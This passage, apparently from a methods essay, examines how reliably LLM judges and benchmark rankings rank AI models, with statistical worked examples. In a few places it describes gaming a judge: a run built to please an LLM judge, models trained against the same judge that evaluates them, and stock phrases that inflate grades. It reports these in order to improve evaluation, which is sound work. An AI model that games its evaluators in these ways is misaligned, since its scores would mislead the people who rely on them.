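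Otero and colleagues also checked statistical significance. Among pairs of runs with no significant difference under human judgments, the LLM's judgments showed a significant difference in 36 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the year, even with equal numbers of queries. They call these false positives, which assumes the human result is correct, but a human test with few queries can also miss a real difference. The human and LLM judgments also covered different queries, which alone would change where some runs ranked. Still, a small error bar around an LLM judge's scores doesn't prove that a lead is real.

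### Should LLMs replace the people?

The strongest argument for replacing human assessors with LLMs is that it saves labour. Soboroff says a typical TREC track needs six trained assessors for two to four weeks. UMBRELA graded passages for all 301 queries of the 2024 track, compared with the assessors' 27, and using more queries reduces noise. Microsoft's Bing has used LLMs alongside expert human labellers since late 2022. Upadhyay and colleagues found that having people correct the LLM's grades brought the ranking no closer to the fully human one.

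Soboroff, one of Upadhyay's co-authors, argues in his own paper against replacing human judges with LLMs. Search engines decide which documents are relevant, so an LLM that grades documents for relevance is just another search system. If it supplies the answer key, no system can score higher than it does, and a better system would lose points wherever the two disagreed. Soboroff acknowledges that human answer keys impose the same limit. But search engines exist to serve people, so human judgment is a more sensible limit.

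Clarke and Dietz tested a related danger by entering a run built to score well with an LLM judge. They collected documents from 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o choose and order the best ones, using a different prompt from UMBRELA's. The run came fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under the human assessors. They then simulated reordering every TREC system's results by UMBRELA's own grades. Scores from the human assessors mostly improved, so the LLM's grades contained useful information. But τ between the human and LLM rankings fell to 0.63 for the best 60 systems and to −0.40 for the best five. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA but between 0.68 and 0.72 under the human assessors.

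A judge can therefore become useless once everyone follows its advice, even if the advice is good. This also matters for supportive conversation, because developers often train models on LLM feedback. If model A's developer trained it to score well with the same LLM that the research group uses as a judge, A's lead is very weak evidence that it is the better model.

Even a correct grade may have a poor basis. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) asked LLMs to mark the relevant passages in Wikipedia articles that people had already marked up. The LLMs had particular trouble when only a short passage in a long article was relevant, and the researchers concluded that LLMs can reduce the human work but can't replace it.

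The minimum acceptable τ is partly a matter of convention. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, suggest at least 0.9 for replacing human labels, because Voorhees found 0.896 between two sets of human judgments in one year's TREC data. That standard is reasonable for a large set of systems but would be a poor one for six models, because a single reversed pair already lowers τ to 0.87 and the group has no human ranking to compare with.

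The evidence from search supports using an LLM judge to separate strong systems from weak ones, but not to pick a winner among the strong ones. The research group's top three models scored within half a mark of each other, so its panel of models probably resembles TREC's best 20 more than all 75.

### Test whether the judge is equally accurate for each model

Differential bias can reverse the order of two models even when their scores are not nearly tied. The best test for this bias needs correct labels for a sample of each model's answers. Fiedler ran such a test on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions whose answer key supplies the labels.

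Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions and explained their reasoning. Two LLM judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, assessed the reasoning without seeing the final answer. In biology, Gemma 3 was correct 76.6 percent of the time and Qwen 71.8 percent, but both judges rated Qwen's reasoning much higher.

Youden's J shows what went wrong. It is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. The 95 percent intervals are in brackets, and negative differences favour Qwen.

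| Judge | J for Gemma 3's answers | J for Qwen's answers | Gemma 3 minus Qwen, raw | Gemma 3 minus Qwen, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.094 [−0.056, 0.247] | 0.382 [0.276, 0.494] | −12.7 points [−17.3, −7.9] | −33.0 points [−49.3, −19.4] |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 [0.027, 0.340] | 0.528 [0.415, 0.639] | −11.5 points [−16.5, −6.3] | −21.8 points [−34.1, −11.7] |

Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Both judges accepted at least 97 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 percent of Gemma 3's. The difference in J between the two models was −0.289 for Mistral Large (interval −0.456 to −0.125) and −0.347 for Gemma 4 (interval −0.505 to −0.190). Neither interval includes zero. Gemma 4 underrated a model from its own family, so self-preference doesn't explain the difference, at least not in any simple way.

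The last column shows an attempt to repair the scores. If a judge says yes to a share $p$ of a model's answers, and has specificity $q_0$, the standard correction estimates the model's true accuracy as

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{J}$$

To save on labelling, a group might measure $q_0$ and $J$ on one model's answers and use them for both models. Fiedler simulated this with labels for Qwen's answers only. The specificity then cancels from the comparison, and what remains is

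$$\hat{\theta}_A - \hat{\theta}_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{J}$$

When $J$ is positive and below 1, this formula widens the gap between two models but never changes which is ahead. Dividing the raw difference of −12.7 points by Qwen's $J$ of 0.382 gives about −33 points. The raw difference was already wrong, and the borrowed correction made the error much larger, with an interval that excluded the true difference by a wide margin.

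Having labels for both models helped somewhat. The same formula with separate values for each model gave an interval of −63.5 to 52.8 points for Mistral Large, which is too wide to be useful. PPI++ did better. This method starts from each model's accuracy on the labelled answers and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the rest, giving the verdicts less weight when the judge is bad. It put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, about three times its true lead.

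On the mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied, with Gemma 3 ahead by 0.3 points. The judges' J values for the two models were close enough that the intervals for the difference included zero, so a quick check would have found no problem. Yet the borrowed correction put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie. Fiedler therefore treats similar J values as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction.

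Supportiveness has no answer key, so to run this test the research group would need people to label a sample of replies from each of its six models. Without those labels, the group can look for signs of differential bias but can't measure it.

### Judges can agree with one another and not with people

In Fiedler's biology test, adding a second judge from another developer would have reassured a research group that the wrong model was better. LLM judges can also agree closely with each other while ranking models differently from people. In a 2026 study that ranked six models on a quality that people have to judge, concordance was 0.971 among the LLM judges, close to perfect, and 0.579 among the human raters. The rank correlation between the human order and the judges' order was 0.545.

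The judges' near-perfect agreement with each other clearly didn't extend to people. It is less certain how wrong the judges were. If people agree only moderately with each other, their average ranking is itself uncertain, and even an ideal judge wouldn't match it exactly. With only six models, a correlation of 0.545 could also easily arise by chance. The result is best read as a failure to confirm the judges' ranking. This result and the similar gap that Huang and colleagues found in real support conversations are reasons to be cautious about statements like "our judges agreed at 0.97".

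A judge can also rank systems correctly but misjudge the size of the gaps between them. In another 2026 study, on decompiled code (source code reconstructed from finished software), an LLM judge agreed with a human rater about the order but reported a gap 2.8 times as large. In the score model, the judge's scale $b$ was 2.8 times the person's. This difference in scale doesn't affect the conclusion that A is better than B, but it makes it unsafe to conclude that A is far better. MT-Bench scores show the same problem without any human data. Gemini's lead over Qwen was zero with Qwen as the judge, 0.6 marks with Llama and 2.7 with Gemini.

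### Checks that need no raters

A group without human ratings can still test its ranking, and the obvious first check is whether length affects the marks. The group could take 50 of model B's replies and write longer versions that repeat the same support in more words. Suppose the new versions average 100 words longer and score 0.2 marks higher. If model A's replies are typically 150 words longer than B's, length alone could account for about 0.3 marks, which is A's entire lead. Whether A should rank above B would then depend on whether the extra words help anyone.

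The same method works for style. The group can add headings, remove exclamation marks or insert phrases the rubric mentions, and then compare the marks. Arabzadeh and Clarke cite experiments in which adding the words of a search query to a document, or just a statement that the document was relevant, could lead an LLM to grade it as relevant. The equivalent for a supportive reply would be to put a sentence such as "I hear how much pain you're in" at the top of an otherwise useless answer.

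A probe only tests a preference that somebody has thought of. It also can't show whether the preference is a mistake. A grieving person, for example, may want a longer reply. If a probe changes two models' marks by the same amount, the feature it tests doesn't affect their order, so the group should run it on every model's replies.

Replies whose correct order is known in advance can test whether the judge detects quality at all. The group can copy some of model C's replies and damage the copies, for example by deleting the sentence that responds to the person's loss or adding a dangerous remark about medication. The judge should score the damaged versions lower nearly every time. HealthBench's scoring often failed a similar test when Farrow and colleagues inserted medical errors. Another control is a fixed reply, such as three warm sentences that ignore the message entirely. If it ranks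 above model F, either F's replies are very poor or the judge is unreliable.

Passing doesn't prove much about the top of the ranking, because telling a good reply from a deliberately damaged one is far easier than telling A's replies from B's. The group could make the damage more subtle, but eventually it would no longer be sure that the altered reply was worse, and it would need raters again.

Finally, the group can compare its ranking with rankings from other benchmarks. A supportiveness ranking should resemble rankings on related qualities, which psychologists call convergent evidence, and resemble rankings on unrelated qualities less, which they call discriminant evidence. A 2026 study used rank correlations this way across 56 benchmarks, but the two benchmarks in Zhu and colleagues' experiment are enough to show how the check works and where it can mislead.

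On MT-Bench, the judges' combined ranking of the five models was Gemini, GPT-5.2, Claude, Llama, Qwen. On MindEval, it was Claude, GPT-5.2, Gemini, Llama, Qwen. The two rankings agree on seven of the ten pairs of models, so τ is 0.4. All seven pairs include Llama or Qwen, the two weakest models on both benchmarks, and the top three models appear in reverse order. This is only a hint that MindEval measures something other than general chat ability, because three models would be reversed by chance one time in six and MT-Bench's top three were nearly tied.

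The same example shows why a group should recalculate these correlations without its weakest models. A model that can barely follow a conversation will do badly at empathy, arithmetic and everything else. If the panel includes enough such models, any two benchmarks will appear to measure the same thing.

General ability is also a problem for Huang and colleagues' check that scores reproduce a known order of models by capability. A judge that ignored supportiveness and rewarded only capability would get the best possible result, so this check needs to be paired with a discriminant check, which tests whether the scores measure something other than general ability.

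Two rankings can also agree because the same LLM judged both benchmarks. Its preference for certain kinds of prose will make the rankings more alike, whatever the benchmarks are about. Ideally the related benchmark uses different judges and the unrelated one uses an answer key. The research group could compare its ranking with those from MindEval, a therapy benchmark, and GSM8K, whose mathematics problems a program can mark. Agreement with MindEval wouldn't prove that either ranking matches what people in distress find supportive, since both could reflect the same mistaken idea of support. But if the order from A to F followed the mathematics scores more closely than the therapy scores, the group should stop calling it a ranking of supportiveness.

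## Choosing the panel and computing the ranks

Two of K-Bench's three judges were also in the panel of models being ranked, and the scores from one of those two determined which model came first. K-Dense could have avoided this by choosing three judges from outside the panel, but no analysis could fully correct it once the scores were in. Several of the decisions that make a ranking defensible have to come before any model answers a question.

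### Before the first run

Suppose the research group wants to run its supportive-conversation benchmark again and publish a ranking that other people can rely on. It should take these steps:

1. Write a rule for which models enter, such as "the most capable model that each of six named developers sells to the public on 1 March".
2. Write down the whole analysis, including what happens when a model refuses to answer and how large a lead has to be to count. Publish it, with a date, before collecting any scores.
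3. Choose judges that are not in the panel, ideally from developers that have no model in it.
4. Send every model the same 200 messages under the same settings, and have every judge score every reply.
5. Compare the models in pairs. For each message and each judge, subtract one model's mark from the other's, then average the differences.
6. Record the exact version of every model and judge, with the dates, settings and prompts. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name.

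The entry rule stops the group from dropping a model after seeing its score, but it can't make developers take part. MLCommons, an industry association that grades chatbots for safety, lists three graded systems on its results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. The page also names three systems that met the entry requirements but are missing because their providers prohibit benchmarking or asked for their results to be left out.

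Researchers who plan their analysis after seeing the data can drift toward the result they hoped for, even when each choice is sensible. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had an LLM judge score five models on five measures and compared its scores with human ratings. They left two measures, harmfulness and stereotyping, out of the judge's overall score because these correlated negatively with the human ratings. Leaving them out was reasonable, since neither has much to do with the task of interpreting an interview. But dropping measures because they disagree with human ratings tends to make the judge look closer to people, and deciding in advance which measures to drop would have avoided this doubt.

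A benchmark also needs a rule for handling refusals. K-Bench keeps only the tasks that ran under all nine models, which is fair to the nine, but which tasks count then depends on the panel. Adding a tenth model that refused more requests would have removed more tasks, and this might have changed the order of the other nine.

Comparing on the same message (step 5) makes small leads easier to detect. Some messages are hard to answer well, and they pull down every model's mark. If two models' marks have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlate at $r$ across messages, the variance of their difference is

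$$\sigma^2_{A-B} = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

With standard deviations of 2 marks and a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a standard deviation of 2. If each model had answered a separate set of messages, the correlation would be zero and the standard deviation would be 2.83. Over 200 messages, the standard error of the average difference is 0.14 with shared messages and 0.20 with separate ones, so the group would need 400 separate messages per model to match the precision of 200 shared ones.

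### An interval for every rank

A ranking from 200 messages depends partly on which 200 the group happened to write. Resampling, or bootstrapping, estimates how much. The group draws 200 messages at random from the original 200, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each time a message is drawn, all six models' marks for it are included. The group then recomputes the averages, ranks the models, and repeats the process a few thousand times. If a model's rank lies between 2 and 3 in the middle 95 percent of the repeats, its rank interval is 2–3.

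For the six invented models, we can roughly predict the resampling results from the standard error of 0.14. Model A leads B by 0.3 marks, or 2.1 standard errors, so B would overtake A in about 1.7 percent of the repeats. C would overtake B in about 8 percent.

| Model | Average mark | Rank interval from resampling | Rank range allowing for all 15 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.4 | 1 | 1–2 |
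| B | 8.1 | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| C | 7.9 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| D | 7.2 | 4 | 4–5 |
| E | 6.8 | 5 | 4–5 |
| F | 5.9 | 6 | 6 |

The last column uses a stricter threshold because six models form 15 pairs. If the group accepts a 5 percent chance of a false lead in each pair, the chance of at least one false lead can be much higher. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5 percent by 15, which raises the lead needed to clearly beat another model from 0.28 marks to 0.42. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that clearly beat it, and its worst is six minus the number it clearly beats.

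On this stricter test, A is clearly better than C, but B can't be separated from either of them. Tiers can't show this, because putting all three in the top tier hides A's lead over C, and any line between them would separate B from a model it is tied with. The group could instead publish a partial order, which lists only the pairs it can separate. Here, A is ahead of C, A, B and C are all ahead of D and E, and F is last. This takes a sentence for six models but would be unreadable for 40, where tiers are probably the better choice.

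These intervals account only for variation from the choice of messages. Resampling two or three judges would be too crude to help, so the group can compute the intervals separately for each judge.

In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 42 models on KINA, a set of 899 ten-option questions from 261 fields. The top three models scored 53.2, 49.9 and 48.6 percent. Jin and colleagues warn that gaps below about two points are too small to resolve, so second and third place are effectively tied. They describe the leaderboard as tiers, with a small group above 48 percent and a dense one between 38 and 45. But models at opposite ends of the dense tier are seven points apart, well above the two-point limit. The tiers show where scores cluster, so models in the same tier aren't necessarily tied.

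Jin and colleagues also drew random subsets of the questions and checked whether the top ten kept their order. With half of the questions, Kendall's τ between the subset's ranking and the full ranking averaged 0.89, and the leader stayed first 94 percent of the time. With 90 percent of the questions, τ rose to 0.97 and the leader always stayed first. They call these numbers preliminary.

The second result sounds better than it is, because a subset with 90 percent of the questions is nearly the same test. For a random share $\rho$ of $N$ questions, drawn without repeats, the variance of a model's subset average around its full average is

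$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

where $\sigma^2/N$ is the ordinary sampling variance of the full test. At $\rho$ = 0.5 the second factor is 1, so half-size subsets vary about as much as a fresh set of 899 questions would. At $\rho$ = 0.9 it is 0.11, and the scores move only a third as much as they should. The figures to use are therefore 0.89 and 94 percent.

A shortened benchmark can also agree closely with the full ranking and still give unstable results. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) cut 15 benchmarks to about a third of their questions, chosen for quality. The short versions produced nearly the same ranking of 14 models as the full versions, with an average τ of 0.93. But when they compared rankings from random resamples with one another, the average τ was 0.69, and 0.58 for benchmarks of knowledge and understanding. At 0.58, about a fifth of model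 pairs switch order between resamples.

### Five models are too few to check a judge

Adding messages narrows the rank intervals, but it can't make up for a small panel when the group wants to know whether two rankings agree. In the study by Han and colleagues, for example, five models each wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all 3,560 sentences, and trained raters scored a sample of 60, 12 per model.

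| Model | Rank from people | Rank from the LLM judge | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Command R+ | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation for $n$ models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. The squares add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.60. That looks like moderate agreement, but Han and colleagues report p = 0.28, which means that unrelated rankings would often produce a correlation this far from zero.

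Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, and 21 of these orders would agree with the human ranking at least as well as the judge's did. A judge that ordered the models at random would do this well 17.5 percent of the time. Even a correlation of 0.90 would not be conclusive, since 10 of the 120 orders (8.3 percent) give a correlation at least that far from zero in either direction. (Han and colleagues give p = 0.04 for two correlations of 0.90 in their study, which matches the usual approximation, but that approximation is unreliable for so few models.) Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would pass the usual 5 percent test. With six models, a correlation of about 0.89 would be enough.

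Having the judge score more excerpts wouldn't change this, because the sample size for a correlation between rankings is the number of models. Five models are too few to settle the question, so the result isn't evidence that the judge is bad either.

Han and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are better at eliminating weak models than at choosing the best one, but their study adds little support for this. People and the judge agreed on the bottom two models, but a random ranking would pick the same two one time in ten. One of the two, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often broke off mid-sentence, which any judge should notice. The conclusion is still plausible, and evidence from search engines also supports it.

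### How a newcomer can change the winner

Many benchmarks combine several tasks into one ranking, and under some common ways of doing this, the winner can depend on which models are included. The simplest example is the Borda count, which gives a model one point on each task for every model it beats.

Suppose a benchmark tests three models on five tasks. The models rank A, B, C on three tasks and B, C, A on the other two.

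| Model | Points from the first three tasks | Points from the other two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

B wins, 7 to 6. If C is removed, A wins, because it beats B on three tasks and loses on two. A and B performed the same in both cases, and C was worse than B on every task. Including C helped B because C also beat A on the two tasks that A lost to B, which moved A from second place to last on those tasks.

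In practice, adding a model to the panel can reverse the order of models already in it. HELM, an evaluation suite, records several metrics for each language model on the 57 subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU, including accuracy, response time and answer length. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) took the 15 most accurate models on high-school world history and ranked them by their average position on those three metrics, which gives the same order as a Borda count. Claude 3 Opus came third. When Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, was added, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind two models it had been ahead of. Llama 2 had answered faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's position on response time but not GPT-3.5's. The paper found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. Mean win rate, a popular measure, has the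 same problem because it produces the same ranking as the Borda count.

An obvious alternative is to compare models two at a time and let the majority of tasks or metrics decide each pair. A third model then can't affect the order of the first two. But the results may not form a ranking at all. On formal logic, HELM's metrics order three models like this:

- Accuracy: GPT-4, Qwen 1.5, GPT-3.5
- Response time: Qwen 1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4
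- Answer length: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen 1.5

GPT-4 beats Qwen 1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen 1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so no model comes first.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule escapes every such problem. His theorem covers rules that turn several orderings of three or more alternatives into one overall ranking, whatever the orderings are. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

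- If every task puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order A and B.
- No single task always decides the result.

The Borda count breaks the second condition. Majority comparison meets all three but sometimes fails to produce a ranking.

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use only the order on each task. The research group averages marks, so it can add a seventh model without changing A's 8.4 or B's 8.1, as long as its judge reads each reply on its own. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, confirmed this difference on GLUE, an older language-understanding benchmark. They started with two random systems from its leaderboard, added others one at a time up to 30, and counted how often a newcomer changed the existing order. Newcomers never changed the order with averages, but did so about eight times per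 run with the Borda count. However, averaging assumes that a mark is worth the same on every task, which is a strong assumption if one task measures accuracy and another measures seconds.

Gordienko and colleagues looked for conditions under which majority comparison is guaranteed to produce a ranking. They describe three:

- The models can be lined up so that each metric has one favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. If the models stand in order of size, for example, speed might favour the smallest and accuracy a large one.
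- In any subset of the models, there is a group that every metric places entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- Any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

The first two also require an odd number of metrics. Any one of the three is enough, but a ranking can exist without them.

In HELM's data, majority comparison produced a consistent ranking in 93.65 percent of 198,702 cases, compared with 66.64 percent for random orderings. Each case combined one subject with one set of models and one set of metrics. This is encouraging, although four of the six metrics were slightly different ways of counting correct answers. Every case produced a ranking when the set was three accuracy metrics, but 80.84 percent did when it was one accuracy metric, response time and answer length. A benchmark that combines qualities as different as warmth and safety is probably closer to the more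 varied set of metrics.

They then resampled the questions in the cases that used accuracy, time and length and already had a consistent ranking. On average, the winner still beat every other model in 87.1 percent of the resamples, and the entire order stayed the same in 75.6 percent. If cases without a consistent ranking count as failures, the full order held only about 61 percent of the time. Most of the panels were also small. Of the 83, 60 were random sets of three to five models, and a longer ranking has more places where the order can change.

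When the majority comparisons do not form a ranking, Gordienko and colleagues advise checking whether one model still beats all the others. If none does, they suggest publishing the smallest group of models whose members each beat every model outside it. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, 40 of 80 datasets produced a full ranking and another 21 had a single winner. For 18 of the remaining 19, the models could be narrowed to a shortlist. This procedure seems sensible for benchmarks that combine unlike qualities, because readers can see from a shortlist that the comparisons conflict, which a Borda score would hide.

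### Scores that have no zero

Some benchmarks never give a reply a mark. A judge sees two replies and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns the wins and losses into scores. The most common choice is the Bradley–Terry model. If models $i$ and $j$ have scores $w_i$ and $w_j$, the chance that $i$ wins is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_i-w_j)}}$$

Equal scores give each side a 50 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 1 raises the leader's chance to 73 percent. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same kind of scale in different units, with a lead of 400 points meaning odds of ten to one.

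The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the scale has no fixed zero, as in the many-facet Rasch model. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) makes the scores add up to zero by convention. Suppose three models score 1, 0 and −1, and a fourth joins that is three points below the weakest. For the scores to add up to zero again, they must become 2, 1, 0 and −3. The middle model has gone from 0 to 1, although its chances against the other two have not changed. Under a rule such as "models above zero are good enough", it would have passed only after a bad model joined.

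Shah and colleagues also require the comparisons to connect all the models. If the group compared A, B and C only with one another, and D, E and F only with one another, any distance between the two trios would fit the data equally well.

Under Bradley–Terry, a third model can change the order of two others, even though the predicted result between those two depends only on the difference in their scores. When every pair meets equally often, the fitted scores rank the models by total wins, which is the Borda order. If the five tasks in the earlier example count as five comparisons for each pair, Bradley–Terry gives B a 58 percent chance of beating A, although A won three of their five comparisons, because the scores must also fit B's perfect record against C. Without C, A has a 60 percent chance of beating B.

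Percentiles and z-scores depend on the panel even more directly. A z-score is a model's distance from the panel's average, measured in the panel's standard deviations:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{s}$$

In the research group's table, the average is 7.38 and the standard deviation 0.86, so model D, with 7.2, has a z-score of −0.21. Without model F, the average rises to 7.68, the standard deviation falls to 0.59, and D's z-score drops to −0.81. D also goes from beating 40 percent of the other models to beating 25 percent, although its replies haven't changed. Removing a model can't change the order of the others on a single task, but it can when a benchmark averages z-scores over several tasks, because the spread of the panel's scores on each task determines how much that task counts.

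### Comparing with a fixed model

An anchor makes relative scores comparable across runs. The easiest anchor to set up is a reference model that enters every run, and the research group could keep model C for this. If A leads C by 0.5 this year and a new model leads C by 0.9 next year, the new model is about 0.4 ahead of A, even though the two never appeared in the same run. Developers withdraw old models, so the group should also store C's replies so that any future judge can score them again alongside the new ones.

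The best-known benchmark built around a reference is AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. It sends a chatbot 12,000 unpublished prompts designed to draw out harmful replies in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. A combination of language models, some trained on human labels, then decides which replies break the rules. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, divide the system's share of violating replies by that of a reference system and grade the result:

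| Grade | Violating replies |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1 percent of all replies |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's share |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

MLCommons was still using this scale in June 2026. Only one of its five grades, "Excellent", is an absolute judgment, although they all sound like one. The other four compare a system with a reference score. MLCommons takes the two best performers among openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their scores as the reference, so at least two such models always earn "Good" or better.

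The reference can change even though the method for choosing it stays the same. Suppose the reference breaks the rules in 2 percent of its replies. A system at 1.8 percent is "Good". If better small models appear and the reference falls to 1 percent, the same system becomes "Fair". Ghosh and colleagues intend this, so that expectations rise as the technology improves. It suits a buyer choosing among today's systems, but grades from different years can't be compared unless the reports also give the underlying percentages.

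Ghosh and colleagues are only partly right that the reference offsets much of the evaluator's bias. They tuned the evaluator to miss few violations, so it often flags harmless replies. They expect this to affect grades much less, because it happens with the reference too. Dividing removes an error that multiplies both shares by the same factor, but false alarms mostly add to both. Suppose an evaluator catches every violation and also flags 1 percent of harmless replies. A system with a true rate of 0.8 percent, against 2 percent for the reference, has a ratio of 0.4 and should be graded "Very Good". But the measured rates are about 1.8 and 3.0 percent, which gives a ratio of 0.6 and a grade of "Good". Even a flawless system would have a measured rate of 1 percent, ten times the limit for "Excellent". Ghosh and colleagues do warn that a system's margin of error can span more than one grade.

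Anchors can be questions instead of models. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, gave test items to nine reference models, 40 times each, and used the pass rates to estimate each item's difficulty. The items covered refusing harmful requests, refusing too much, following instructions and resisting flattery. A new model is tested on the same items with their difficulties held fixed, so adding it doesn't change the other models' scores. The zero point is again a convention, here the average ability of the nine reference models. If a new model is too strong for the items, a search procedure looks for harder ones that it passes about half the time, and the nine reference models are tested on those too. This may work less well as models improve, because when all nine nearly always fail an item, their pass rates give little information about how hard it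 is.

### Comparing with people

Reference models and anchor items keep a scale steady, but they don't connect it to anything outside AI. One way to do that is to rank human work alongside the models' work, as OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of workplace tasks, does. OpenAI based the tasks on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the results are documents, spreadsheets, presentations and the like. An expert in the field sees the task and two pieces of work, one by the model and one by a human expert, and ranks them without knowing which is which.

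Each model therefore has its own record of wins, ties and losses against people. Adding another model to the leaderboard doesn't change that record, so GDPval avoids the problem that C caused for A and B.

Ties make the numbers easy to misread. GDPval's public leaderboard reports both a win rate and a rate of wins plus ties. Suppose a model wins 40 comparisons out of 100, ties 25 and loses 35. Its 40 percent win rate makes it look worse than the professionals, although it won slightly more often than it lost. Its combined rate of 65 percent makes its lead look larger than it is. With that many ties, a model as good as the professionals would have a win rate of 37.5 percent and a combined rate of 62.5 percent. Counting each tie as half a win would put parity at 50 percent.

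The same tasks can also produce a purely relative scale. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives models web browsing and a command line to complete OpenAI's tasks, then derives Elo ratings from blind pairwise comparisons. An Elo rating compares a model only with the other entrants, so it can't be used to compare models with professionals unless professionals' work is also entered.

For the supportive-conversation benchmark, the group could ask trained helpline volunteers to answer the 200 messages and mix their replies in with the models'. Readers would then see which models the judge ranked above the volunteers, not only how the six models ranked against each other. An LLM judge may favour language models' style over human writing, so GDPval's use of human experts as judges is an important part of its design.

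The most ambitious anchor is the scale that Romero and colleagues tie to the whole human population. A model's level on it doesn't depend on which other models take the test. The human results come from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, and a language model extrapolates from them to the whole population. To test this extrapolation, Romero and colleagues had the language model predict the results of a full sample of test-takers from those of a subgroup, and the best version made small errors. But nobody has the data to check the much larger extrapolation from test-takers to everyone on Earth.

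## Which claims a ranking supports

The research group's table shows that the group's judge gave higher marks to model A's replies than to model D's. The group would probably rather claim that A is more supportive than D, or that a clinic looking for a chatbot should choose A, but those claims need evidence beyond these scores.

Kane's method, in which testers write out each claim that leads from a response to a conclusion, shows what that support would have to be. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt it to AI benchmarks. They summarise it as

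$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where $M(F)$ stands for the scores of a set of models $F$, $A$ for some assumptions and $I$ for the conclusion. The scores and the assumptions together have to imply the conclusion. In practice there are four steps:

1. State exactly what you want to conclude.
2. List the conditions under which the scores would justify it.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
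4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, then check it again.

Most conclusions turn out to contain several smaller ones. To get from the marks to "a clinic should choose A", the group has to make four moves:

- From the 200 messages to all messages of the same kind. The models must not have trained on the messages, and the messages must be a large enough random sample.
- From this benchmark to other tests of supportiveness. The order must hold up with other messages, judges and scoring rules.
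- From tests to supportiveness itself. The task and the rubric must capture what people mean by support.
- From supportiveness to a choice. The way the clinic decides must reflect what it values, treat different groups of users fairly and have no harmful side effects.

Kane compares such steps to the spans of a bridge, which is useless if one span fails. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore advise researchers to work on the weakest step. For the research group, that is the step from tests to supportiveness, because nobody has asked people about the replies. Writing another 800 messages would narrow the error bars but wouldn't fix this problem. The first step isn't perfect either, since the group made up its messages instead of sampling them.

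### What carried over from ImageNet

The best evidence that rankings can carry over to new tests comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In a yearly contest, programs sorted the photographs into 1,000 classes, and the best reported error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.57 percent in 2015. Researchers took this as progress on recognising images in general, and Freiesleben and Zezulka reviewed the evidence for that conclusion.

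In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new ImageNet test images by the original procedure and ran well-known models on them. The models did about 11 to 14 percent worse than on the old images, but their order stayed the same. A model just above a pass mark on the old images would have failed on the new ones but kept its place in the ranking. Other researchers tested 16 ImageNet models on different image-classification tasks and found nearly the same order.

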